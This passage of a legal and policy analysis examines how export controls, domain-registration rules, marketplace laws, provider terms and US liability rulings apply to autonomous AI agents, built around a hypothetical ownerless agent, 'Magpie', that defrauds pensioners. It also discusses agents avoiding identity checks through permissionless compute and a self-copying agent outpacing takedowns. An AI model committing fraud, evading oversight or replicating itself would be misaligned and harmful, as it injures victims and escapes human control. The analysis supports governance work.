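In January 2026, the department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to export certain chips to China and Macau, and began to consider them case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the eligible chips include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter must certify that the recipient will use rigorous KYC procedures to prevent prohibited users from reaching the chips over the internet. The exporter must also list any remote users located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

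Those conditions apply only to chips that need a licence. A Chinese company could avoid them by renting chips in a third country, because for years the department had treated rented computing power as outside export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which the department reaffirmed in 2014.

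A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if only a company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the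 rule's demand for "robust due diligence" on customers, including who owns or controls them.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres count together, so a customer cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its work across them.

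Suppose an agent working for a company in Shanghai rents 1,000 H200s in Malaysia. Those chips total about 15.8 million units, so a supplier that knew of the plan would need a licence. The same agent working for a company in Ohio would not trigger this control, because the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on what kind of customer it is. An ownerless agent has no headquarters. It could perhaps inherit those of the company that launched it, but the rule was not written with that question in mind.

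The focus on foreign companies makes sense because export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from rival states. Some proposals to check everyone who buys computing power also concentrate on very large users. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes KYC for compute buyers and a global registry of chips, so that governments could halt the training of dangerously powerful models. An agent that commits fraud from a $5 server would fall far below its thresholds too.

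Export controls offer one useful precedent. The November rule covers later transfers and changes of use, even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale. The duty applies to the hardware itself, so it does not depend on a customer opening an account. That is practical for a few thousand expensive chips in a data centre, but much less so for ordinary servers, which number in the millions and can come from almost anywhere.

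### Who registered the domain name

The European Union has gone further with domain names. Article 28 of NIS2, its 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires registrars, their resellers and the registries that run endings such as .fr to keep accurate and complete registration data. The data must include the domain name, the registration date, and the registrant's name, email address and telephone number. The rule applies to businesses of any size, including services that register names on behalf of customers who want privacy.

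Registrars must also publish their procedures for verifying the data. The directive does not specify exactly how much checking is enough. Its preamble suggests verifying at least one contact method, which a registrar can do by emailing the registrant a link to click. An agent with an inbox can click the link, so the check would show that somebody or something reads the messages, but not that the registrant's name is real. Member states can require more, and a registrar can ask for an identity document when a registration looks suspicious.

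The directive probably helps more with investigating fraud than with preventing it. Registrars once published most registrants' details but began to hide them when the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Commenters on the American cloud proposal complained that this had made it harder for US investigators to get the data. Article 28 requires registrars to publish data that is not personal and to give personal data to "legitimate access seekers" who make a lawful and well-supported request. The registrar must reply within 72 hours but may refuse.

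Member states had until 17 October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law. Many were late, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them. A registrar's exact duties may therefore still depend on the country.

American registrars have a broadly similar duty by contract. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, requires registrars of names ending in .com and most other general endings to collect the registrant's contact details and verify an email address or telephone number within 15 days. If the registrant does not respond, the registrar must check the details manually or suspend the name.

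A reseller could register a domain name as its own and let an agent use it. Under ICANN's standard terms, the reseller, as registrant of record, must then accept liability for harmful use of the name unless it identifies the real user within seven days of receiving reasonable evidence of harm. Victims would benefit from being able to enforce this term directly, but in *Balsam v. Tucows* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a man who had received unwanted emails could not do so, because he was neither a party to the agreement between ICANN and the registrar nor one of its intended beneficiaries.

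### Marketplaces check the seller

Marketplaces have stronger identity duties than hosts, but lawmakers designed those duties to protect buyers from dishonest sellers. The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, targets people who sell stolen or counterfeit goods online. Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act has a similar purpose and covers more sellers.

| | INFORM Consumers Act | Digital Services Act, Article 30 |
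|---|---|---|
| Sellers covered | Those with at least 200 sales of new goods, worth $5,000 or more in total, within 12 months | All business sellers, however little they sell |
| Goods or services | Consumer goods only | Both |
| Details collected | Bank account, tax number and contact details, plus official documents from companies | Contact details, proof of identity, payment account, any trade registration number, and a promise to sell only lawful products or services |
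| When | Within 10 days of the seller reaching the threshold | Before the seller can trade |
| Checking | The marketplace must verify the details within 10 days | The marketplace must make best efforts to assess whether the details are reliable and complete |
| Main gap | Small sellers | Small marketplaces |

If an agent opened an online shop, these laws could help find the person behind it. Suppose an agent sells phone chargers for $25 each on a large American marketplace. It would reach $5,000 with its 200th sale, and the marketplace would then have ten days to collect a bank account and a tax number. The agent could get these only from a person or company. An EU marketplace of substantial size would need proof of the seller's identity before the first sale. In the United States, a fraudulent agent could sell 150 nonexistent chargers and move to another marketplace with $3,750, without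 reaching the threshold.

When the agent is the buyer, neither the INFORM Consumers Act nor Article 30 requires the marketplace to find out anything about it. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, shows the problem. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and agents search the listings and hire them for physical tasks, so the human worker is the seller. The INFORM Consumers Act does not apply because errands are not consumer goods. Article 30 could apply if the worker were running a business and the agent were buying for a private individual in the EU, but the marketplace would then have to identify the worker, not the agent.

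European tax law has the same bias. Since 2023, the DAC7 directive has required platforms to identify people who sell personal services and to report their earnings. A government could therefore have a record of a worker who earned €40 from a fraudulent agent, but no record of the agent.

One reason to check sellers first is that buyers usually pay before they receive anything, so they bear more of the risk. Another is that a marketplace has far fewer sellers than buyers, and asking everyone who orders a charger for a passport would be burdensome. But when a buyer hires someone to go somewhere and do something, the worker faces risks too. The worker may enter a stranger's home, carry a package without knowing what it contains, or unwittingly help with a crime. A marketplace could reasonably ask for more proof of identity from a buyer who wants an envelope moved than from one who wants a photograph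 of a restaurant menu.

### Screening the order as well as the buyer

Companies that make synthetic DNA already use this approach. When a laboratory orders a genetic sequence, the company compares it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it matches, the company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for it. In the United States, this screening has been largely voluntary. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory in the EU, which had no general requirement. The model suits agents because a sequence's danger doesn't depend on who orders it. It works less well for servers,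 since an order for a $5 server reveals almost nothing about how the server will be used.

### Computing sold without accounts

An agent can avoid all these checks by buying from a seller that does not perform them. Such sellers include services like Conway Cloud and decentralised networks, where software matches buyers with many separate owners who rent out their machines. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) calls this "permissionless compute" because no company has to approve the buyer, and gives Venice.ai and Phala as examples. Venice.ai sells the use of openly available AI models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Phala offers servers with secure hardware, which can prove what code is running while keeping its data private.

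The paper is speculative design about agents that carry out the wishes of the dead, not a survey of the market, and companies can change their terms. But the objection does not depend on these two companies. If identity checks became common, more agents with something to hide would look for sellers that skipped them, and some sellers would probably try to win their business. Cryptocurrency alone is not the problem, since a seller can accept it and still require an account.

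Machines in a decentralised network are still subject to the law, because each has an owner, a location and an internet connection. Under the American proposal, any US person who offered servers would be a provider, so somebody in Texas who rented out a spare machine through such a network could have the same duty as a large company. It would be difficult to enforce that duty against thousands of small owners, many of them abroad. Secure hardware could also prevent an owner from seeing what a customer was doing. The owner could still switch the machine off, but would first need to learn that it was running a harmful agent.

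Identity checks may still be worth having even if some agents can avoid them. According to Qu and colleagues, a self-copying agent persists when it starts new copies faster than providers remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). Suppose an agent starts ten copies a day with ordinary hosts and two on decentralised networks, while providers remove five a day, so it gains seven. If identity checks kept it off ordinary hosts, it would start only two a day, and if removals continued at five, it would soon run out of copies.

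The removal rate is the weak point in this example. Ordinary hosts might remove five copies a day because they answer complaints, while decentralised networks might remove only one. At the lower rate, the agent would still gain a copy a day, although it would grow much more slowly than before. Whether identity checks can contain such an agent therefore depends partly on whether anyone can get the remaining sellers to act.

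An agent that deals with the public needs more than computing power. Magpie can move its website to a decentralised network, but its emails still direct pensioners to a domain name, which a registrar or registry can disable wherever the server is. Magpie can then buy another name, but the records and powers of ordinary companies remain useful even if some of its suppliers don't check who their customers are.

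### What Magpie's sellers would have had to ask

The host had no duty to identify Magpie under current American law. If the cloud proposal were final, the host would have had to find out whether its customer was a US person before renting out the server. A payment from an unknown wallet would not have been enough to establish that, so the host would have had to ask for more information or refuse the sale. This would have been the most effective rule in Magpie's case, because the developer would have had to supply a real identity, steal one or find a less careful host. If the developer were an American who gave a real name, however, the host would not have had to keep a record of it, and the bus driver's lawyer might not have been able to get it from the host.

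A registrar in France would have asked for a name, an email address and a telephone number. Magpie could have invented the name and answered a verification email itself. A French victim's lawyer could have requested the data and received a reply within three days, but the reply might have contained only what Magpie had made up. Finding that the name was false would still help, because a registrar can suspend a domain name for inaccurate data without deciding whether the website is a fraud.

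None of these rules would have required the API vendor to identify Magpie. The marketplace might have had to identify the worker who forwarded the bank card, but not the agent that ordered the errand.

Two of Magpie's orders each contained useful evidence on its own. The registrar could have compared the requested domain name with those of well-known banks, charities and pension services, and the marketplace could have noticed that collecting an envelope and posting it to another address is a common way to move stolen property. Either check would sometimes flag an honest customer, such as a local charity that helps people with their pensions, but a reviewer could resolve most of these cases by asking for an explanation and evidence. Neither company would need to know in advance whether the customer was a person or an agent.

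## Terms of service and how providers enforce them

No statute required the companies that sold to Magpie to ask about its purpose, but most large providers ban fraud in their terms of service. These terms cover small purchases and domestic customers, which many of the identity rules do not. However, the provider both writes the terms and decides whether a customer has broken them.

### Who can open an account

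Providers generally expect their customer to be a person or an organisation. Amazon Web Services asks customers to confirm that they can legally enter into contracts, and Taskrabbit, a marketplace for household jobs and errands, accepts only adults who can do so. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for businesses is with an organisation, and it forbids customers to buy, sell or transfer API keys, the codes that let software use a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits automated account creation. An agent that signed itself up would therefore break the rules even if it used the account only for harmless work.

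An agent can instead use an account that somebody else opened, and the account holder is then responsible for what it does. Amazon's cloud customers are responsible for activity under their accounts whether or not they authorised it, unless Amazon's breach of the agreement caused it. The operator with the $6,531 bill would have struggled to blame the agent for this reason too. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what their agents do, for any purchases, and for supervision that suits the task and its possible consequences. Anthropic's consumer terms also make users responsible for the actions Claude takes. Vercel, a web host, now counts third-party tools as "Authorized Users". Its *Updates to legal terms* explains that customers are bound by what these tools do and must report any unauthorised activity.

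These clauses settle who owes the provider money. They help a victim only if the account holder is real, traceable and able to pay. They also apply only if there is an account, and Conway Cloud advertised that its customers would not need one.

### What the terms forbid

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, deals directly with approved businesses only, but anyone can hold its tokens. The table compares Circle's terms with those of four other providers on the points that matter most to Magpie.

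| Provider | Who can be a direct customer | Most relevant ban | What the provider may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (host) | Anyone who can legally make a contract | Illegal or fraudulent activity | Suspend access immediately on notice if the use could be fraudulent |
| Circle (payment firm) | Approved businesses | Illegal activity | Block a wallet address at its own discretion |
| Taskrabbit (marketplace) | Adults who can legally make a contract | Tasks that break the law | Limit, suspend or end access |
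| OpenAI (API vendor) | Organisations | Deceit, fraud, scams, spam and impersonation | Limit or suspend access, without notice if necessary |
| Anthropic (API vendor) | People and businesses, without automated sign-up | Fraud, phishing and exploiting people because of their age | Warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate |

All the powers in the last column are optional. Most of the bans are broad enough to cover Magpie, and Anthropic's fits it almost exactly because it defines phishing to include domain names that mimic legitimate ones. Anthropic applies the same policy to agents as to other uses, and its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of prohibited uses, such as using an agent to track people online without telling them or getting their consent.

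Some of the rules could also exclude an honest agent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas including finance, insurance and housing. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review some personal advice, such as a recommendation to buy a particular investment, before the customer relies on it. An ownerless agent that gave sound advice about pension investments would have no principal to review it. The agent might hire a financial adviser through a marketplace, but the adviser would need authority to change its recommendations. None of the identity laws for banks, hosts or marketplaces requires this kind of supervision.

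OpenAI once tried to find out what customers intended before it served them. According to the changelog of its usage policies, it reviewed developers' applications and required them to register. It dropped registration in November 2022 and relied on monitoring instead. In October 2026 it brought back advance approval, but only for intermediaries that give other people direct access to its models. Anthropic bans unauthorised resale too. These rules matter for agents because services that sell model calls for stablecoins are often intermediaries, so the model's developer may see an agent's behaviour only as part of a reseller's traffic.

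### From detection to appeal

Enforcement usually starts with software. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists several automated methods, including classifiers, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones. OpenAI also accepts reports from outsiders. Someone who receives a fraudulent email could report it, but would have to guess which company's model wrote it.

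Anthropic's software can block a single output while the customer is using the model. A block does not prove that the customer has broken the rules, since a security researcher may ask some of the same questions as an attacker.

OpenAI staff may review what the software has flagged. The company considers the law, the severity of the violation and the customer's record before choosing a penalty. It may send a warning, which could be enough for a developer whose agent has started sending spam by mistake. A warning to Magpie would achieve little and might prompt it to change vendors.

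Anthropic can also throttle a customer by slowing or limiting their requests. This could work well against agents, because cutting an agent from 10,000 emails a day to 100 prevents most of the harm while somebody investigates. A person who asks ten questions a day might not notice the limit.

The next step is suspension. If a business builds an app on OpenAI's models and one of the app's users breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the business to suspend that user, and can do so itself if the business is slow. It can also suspend the business. The permitted grounds include a legal requirement, a breach of the agreement and a "Security Emergency", which covers a credible risk of harm to a third party. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to give notice, to keep an emergency suspension narrow and to restore access once the customer fixes the problem. Ending the agreement for a serious breach takes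 longer, because the customer has 30 days after written notice to fix it.

Anthropic's contract lets it act if it suspects a violation, which corresponds to the warning signs on the second rung of the ladder of knowledge. Under such a contract, a provider can suspend a customer well before a court would find that the provider knew about the fraud.

The customer can then appeal. OpenAI accepts appeals by email and says it will reverse a penalty if the appeal succeeds. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. An agent that pays through x402 may have no account to log in to, but it could show that it was the same customer by signing a message with its wallet's key. EU law also gives some European customers the right to be told the reasons for a decision and to appeal it.

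### How many customers they ban

Anthropic's account bans have risen steeply. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition gives 1.45 million for the second half, and the July 2026 edition gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 2,100 full-time reviewers, so software presumably makes most of the decisions.

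The increase is hard to interpret. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, and it also bans people for signing up from countries it does not serve. One person with an automated sign-up script could account for thousands of bans. The figures don't show how many of the accounts belonged to agents, how much harm the accounts did or how long they operated before Anthropic banned them.

According to figures quoted in *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11%, compared with 1,700 out of 52,000, or about 3%, in the previous six months. The 42,000 overturned bans were only 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026, but most people who lost an account did not appeal. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million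 mistakes. The real number is probably much lower, because an innocent customer has more reason to appeal than somebody with a thousand disposable accounts.

OpenAI does not publish a comparable total. *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, along with 620 government requests for account data and 146 for the content of conversations. OpenAI publishes case studies on fraud and political manipulation. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

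One of the later cases comes fairly close to an agent customer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency run from Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers wrote some prompts by hand and used an automated chatbot for other conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another investigation, which began with a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI then shared what it found with other companies and the authorities, which can matter more than banning the customer.

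These case studies are useful for learning how abusers work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), for example, describes people who appeared to be in China and used virtual private networks to hide their location. Their work reports for a Facebook campaign recommended creating backup accounts. But the studies cover only customers that OpenAI caught and chose to write about, so they cannot show how many it missed or banned by mistake. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers seldom rely on one platform and may use several AI models. A ban by one vendor may therefore only move the work to another.

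Hosts' transparency reports tend to focus on government demands and copyright complaints, so readers can learn little from them about how quickly a host takes down a scam such as a fake pensions website.

### Why victims can rarely enforce the terms

Under US law, an outsider can usually sue on a contract only if the parties meant to benefit that person. Providers write their contracts to rule this out. OpenAI's business agreement states that it has no intended third-party beneficiaries and gives no one else a right to sue. Amazon's cloud agreement has a similar clause. Even without such a clause, an outsider would face the same difficulty as the plaintiff in *Balsam v. Tucows*, who could not enforce a registrar's agreement with ICANN.

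A specific promise to a victim can be treated differently from a provider's general rules. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), Cecilia Barnes complained that a former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, with nude photographs and her work contact details. She said that a Yahoo executive had promised to deal with the profiles, but that they stayed up for about two months. A federal appeals court allowed her to pursue a claim based on that promise. The claim depended on what Yahoo had told her personally, so the ruling would not help someone who had only read that a company bans abuse.

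Providers can also waive their own rules. OpenAI says publicly that it may grant exceptions to approved partners, and Anthropic says publicly that it can agree to different restrictions with some government customers. But a host might ignore complaints about a customer who pays well, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

One clause in OpenAI's agreement protects the company when victims sue it. If someone sues because a customer used OpenAI's models in a prohibited way, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. This could be valuable if the customer is a large business, but it is worth very little if the customer paid from an anonymous wallet.

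### When a regulator can act

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking published promises, even when it is not a party to the contract. In January 2025 it accused GoDaddy, a large web host and registrar, of misleading customers about the security of its hosting. GoDaddy settled and agreed to set up a proper security programme.

The FTC could bring a similar case against a host that advertised fraud checks on every new website but never ran them. The agency would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. That would be easier if people had used the advertised checks to decide whether to trust a website than if they had never heard of the host.

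Building a case on the usual terms of service is much harder. A provider that says it "may" suspend fraudsters has not promised to do so, and one that forbids fraud has not guaranteed that its customers won't commit it. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their commitments vague. Even a successful case might not compensate anyone, because in 2021 the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to recover money for consumers. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, some of which offer better remedies.

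### The cost of wrongful bans

Aggressive enforcement will hurt some innocent customers, as the earlier screening calculation illustrates. *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, mentions a mass suspension on 5 July 2026 that the company later reported as resolved. The customer who started the thread had lost access a day earlier, so the general fix did not help, and the case went through a separate manual review.

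In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a customer describes a ban on a whole company. Its administrators could no longer see usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses too. They had received no explanation and wondered whether conversations about fertiliser had caused the ban. This is only the customer's account, but it shows how hard it is to avoid another ban without knowing the reason for the first.

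A wrongly suspended customer may also have no claim for its losses. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) reproduces a clause from Anthropic's commercial terms that excludes liability for the consequences of suspending a service. Since victims also cannot make the provider act, its main incentives are commercial, such as its reputation and the revenue it loses with each ban.

### When banks cannot refuse

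Most sellers can turn a customer away for any reason that does not break discrimination law or another specific rule. US banks have had to be more careful since August 2025, when Trump signed an executive order on "debanking". The order opposes refusing people because of their political or religious beliefs, or because the bank objects politically to their lawful business. Banks are supposed to base their decisions on individualised, objective and risk-based analysis. The order also directed regulators to stop criticising banks over reputation risk, the danger that a customer will embarrass the bank.

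The order is still federal policy, and regulators have acted on it. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule against using reputation risk in supervision. In December 2025 the OCC said all nine of the largest national banks had restricted some lawful industries, including digital assets, between 2020 and 2023.

This policy would not protect Magpie. Fraud is not a lawful business, and a signed statement that the customer intends to defraud pensioners is a clearly individualised reason to refuse service. The policy could matter more to a bank that closed every account used by an agent. If the bank had found that such accounts produced unusually high losses, it could defend the decision as risk-based, but it would still have to explain why it had not assessed each customer. Its defence would be weaker if its managers simply disapproved of AI or cryptocurrency.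 The order does not give rejected customers a right to sue, and it concerns financial services, so it does not apply to hosts, registrars or model vendors.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A seller that wants to treat agents differently has to recognise them first. Amazon's terms for its online shop require AI agents to identify themselves and limit them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent could identify itself with a user-agent string, a line of text naming the program that is visiting a website.

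Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose AI assistant can shop on Amazon from the user's own account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that before the launch, Amazon said Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

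On 9 March 2026, a district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access to its computers, whatever its users had permitted. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity accessed its computers at all, because the user accesses them using Perplexity's tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had urged the court to read the law narrowly, welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

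How Comet works mattered to the court's decision. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant, which takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The court concluded that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction.

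According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, the court took the same view of the California claim and sent the case back to the district court. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Perplexity can therefore keep shopping for its users while the lawsuit continues.

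The ruling makes it harder for a website to turn a breach of its terms into a hacking claim against the company that supplies the agent. But it concerns hacking law at an early stage of the case, and it does not give agents a right to hide what they are. Amazon's terms still require agents to identify themselves, and Amazon could try to enforce those terms as a contract, for example by closing the account of a customer who uses Comet.

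An ownerless agent might be in a weaker position than Comet, because the court treated the visitor as a human customer using a tool, and no human customer directs an ownerless agent. A website could therefore argue that the agent's access is unauthorised, but it would still need to find someone to sue.

### Magpie under its sellers' terms

If Magpie's host has terms like Amazon's, the host can suspend the server as soon as it suspects fraud. The host may be unable to prove that Magpie accepted the terms, but this would hardly matter in practice, because Magpie could demand back at most the unused part of $5, and a court would be unlikely to help a fraudster recover it.

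The API vendor sells each model call separately, so it can refuse the next one. If the vendor is a reseller, the model's developer may not know that Magpie exists. The developer could ask the reseller to block Magpie's wallet, or it could cut off the reseller, but that would also affect every honest customer who buys through it. The marketplace has fewer options because the worker has already posted the envelope. It can refuse further errands and keep the messages as evidence.

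Circle could do the most damage to Magpie, by blocking the wallet. This would stop all four kinds of purchase at once, along with any transfer of stolen USDC out of that wallet. Circle's terms allow it to block the wallet without a court order but do not oblige it to.

The bus driver in Ohio can complain to all of these companies, but none of their terms entitle him to a decision. If an employee of the host promised him that the website would be gone by Friday, and he dropped his complaint to the registrar as a result, he might have a claim like Barnes's. It would probably cover only losses caused by relying on the promise, and so not the $9,000, which he lost before he called.

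## When US law makes a provider liable for a customer's harm

The bus driver needs a claim that does not depend on a contract he never signed. He could sue Magpie's developer for fraud, but he would have to find them first. Magpie's suppliers are easier to find, and his lawyer could accuse them of helping with the fraud or of carelessness. In three cases since 2023 about businesses whose customers broke the law, the US Supreme Court has made it harder to hold a company liable for helping. None involved an AI agent, but the companies were in a similar position to Magpie's suppliers.

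### Terrorists on social media

In January 2017, a gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul, and ISIS claimed responsibility. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US statute that covers anyone who aids and abets international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that ISIS used the companies' platforms to recruit members and raise money, and that the companies knew this but did too little to remove the group's accounts.

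The Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the Court took aiding and abetting to mean consciously and culpably taking part in someone else's wrong. The companies' algorithms recommended ISIS content to some users, but they sorted everyone's content the same way. The family also had to connect the companies' help to the nightclub attack, not just to ISIS in general.

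A bank might find it harder to avoid liability under this test, because it knows more about its customers than a social network does. In 2021, a federal appeals court let victims of Hezbollah rockets sue a Lebanese bank for aiding and abetting, and such claims could survive *Taamneh*, according to Transnational Litigation Blog. An API vendor that receives an agent's full instructions with every request may also have more information than Twitter had, although its staff may never read them.

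### Guns for drug cartels

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) concerned seven American gun makers whose products reach Mexican drug cartels. The makers sell to distributors, which sell to shops. Mexico alleged that a small minority of the shops made most of the sales to traffickers, and that the makers knew which ones but kept supplying them for profit.

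A federal statute blocks most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. To sue despite this statute, Mexico had to show that the makers had helped gun shops break gun laws. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not shown this, because it had not identified any particular illegal sale that a maker assisted or explained how the makers would learn about shops two steps down the supply chain. Justice Elena Kagan added that even if the makers knew, it was "far from clear" that selling to rogue dealers on the same terms as everyone else could count as aiding and abetting.

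Kagan also summarised the general law, under which a supplier is usually liable only if it assists a specific wrong. An ordinary merchant isn't liable just because some customers will misuse its goods, and failing to act is rarely enough unless the supplier has an independent duty to act. If a statute required hosts to investigate complaints about agents, a host that ignored a complaint could less easily argue that it had merely failed to act.

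For contrast, Kagan cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so this doctor was buying at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even after federal officials warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction because it had worked to increase the illegal trade, not just tolerated it.

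### Music pirates on the internet

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal file sharing to individual internet connections, and over about two years MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox responded with warnings and temporary suspensions, and could terminate a subscriber after 13 notices. It terminated only 32 subscribers for copyright infringement, but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox maintained that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement MarkMonitor identified.

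A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion for its subscribers' infringement of 10,017 works, or just under $100,000 per work. An appeals court set aside the award so that a jury could recalculate it, but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement by continuing to serve subscribers it knew were infringing. On 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling that Cox had contributed.

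Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider induced infringement, for instance by advertising its service as a tool for piracy, or that it sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, and it was not liable merely for continuing to serve particular accounts it knew were infringing.

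Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third route to liability, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person, may be liable even without wanting anyone to be shot. Cox was not liable under this test because a notice identified a connection but not its user, who might be a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

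In Sotomayor's example, the majority's rule lets a shop sell an internet connection, without fear of liability, to a customer who says he needs it because his last provider cut him off after years of piracy. This hypothetical customer is more like an agent with a stated aim than any of the real customers in these cases are.

### How far these rulings reach

In *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, the Supreme Court interpreted statutes about terrorism and guns, but it relied on general principles of aiding and abetting, so federal courts will probably apply both rulings to other federal claims. *Cox* is a copyright ruling. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects it to help AI companies and online marketplaces as well as internet providers, but only when their users infringe copyright.

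The Supreme Court limited liability again in June 2026, in a case against Cisco. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement had accused the company of supplying technology that helped the Chinese government persecute them. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), the Court held 6–3 that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not make people liable for aiding and abetting. It also held that courts cannot create new kinds of claim under the Alien Tort Statute, which foreigners have used to sue over human rights abuses.

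State law governs most fraud lawsuits, and none of these decisions controls it. Many states make a supplier liable if it actually knew about a fraud and gave substantial assistance. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court said that even ordinary banking transactions can be substantial assistance if the bank knows they are helping a customer commit a specific wrong. That is much less favourable to suppliers than *Cox*. But Ohio's Supreme Court declined to recognise a similar claim in *DeVries Dairy v. White Eagle* (2012), so the bus driver's chances may depend on which state's law applies.

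Trademark law is also less favourable to suppliers. In 1982, the Supreme Court held that a supplier is liable if it continues to supply someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark (Ochoa 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). This is close to the test the Court rejected for copyright, and Ochoa predicts that defendants will now challenge it. In *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications*, Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues (2026) also warn that *Cox* could upset established trademark law.

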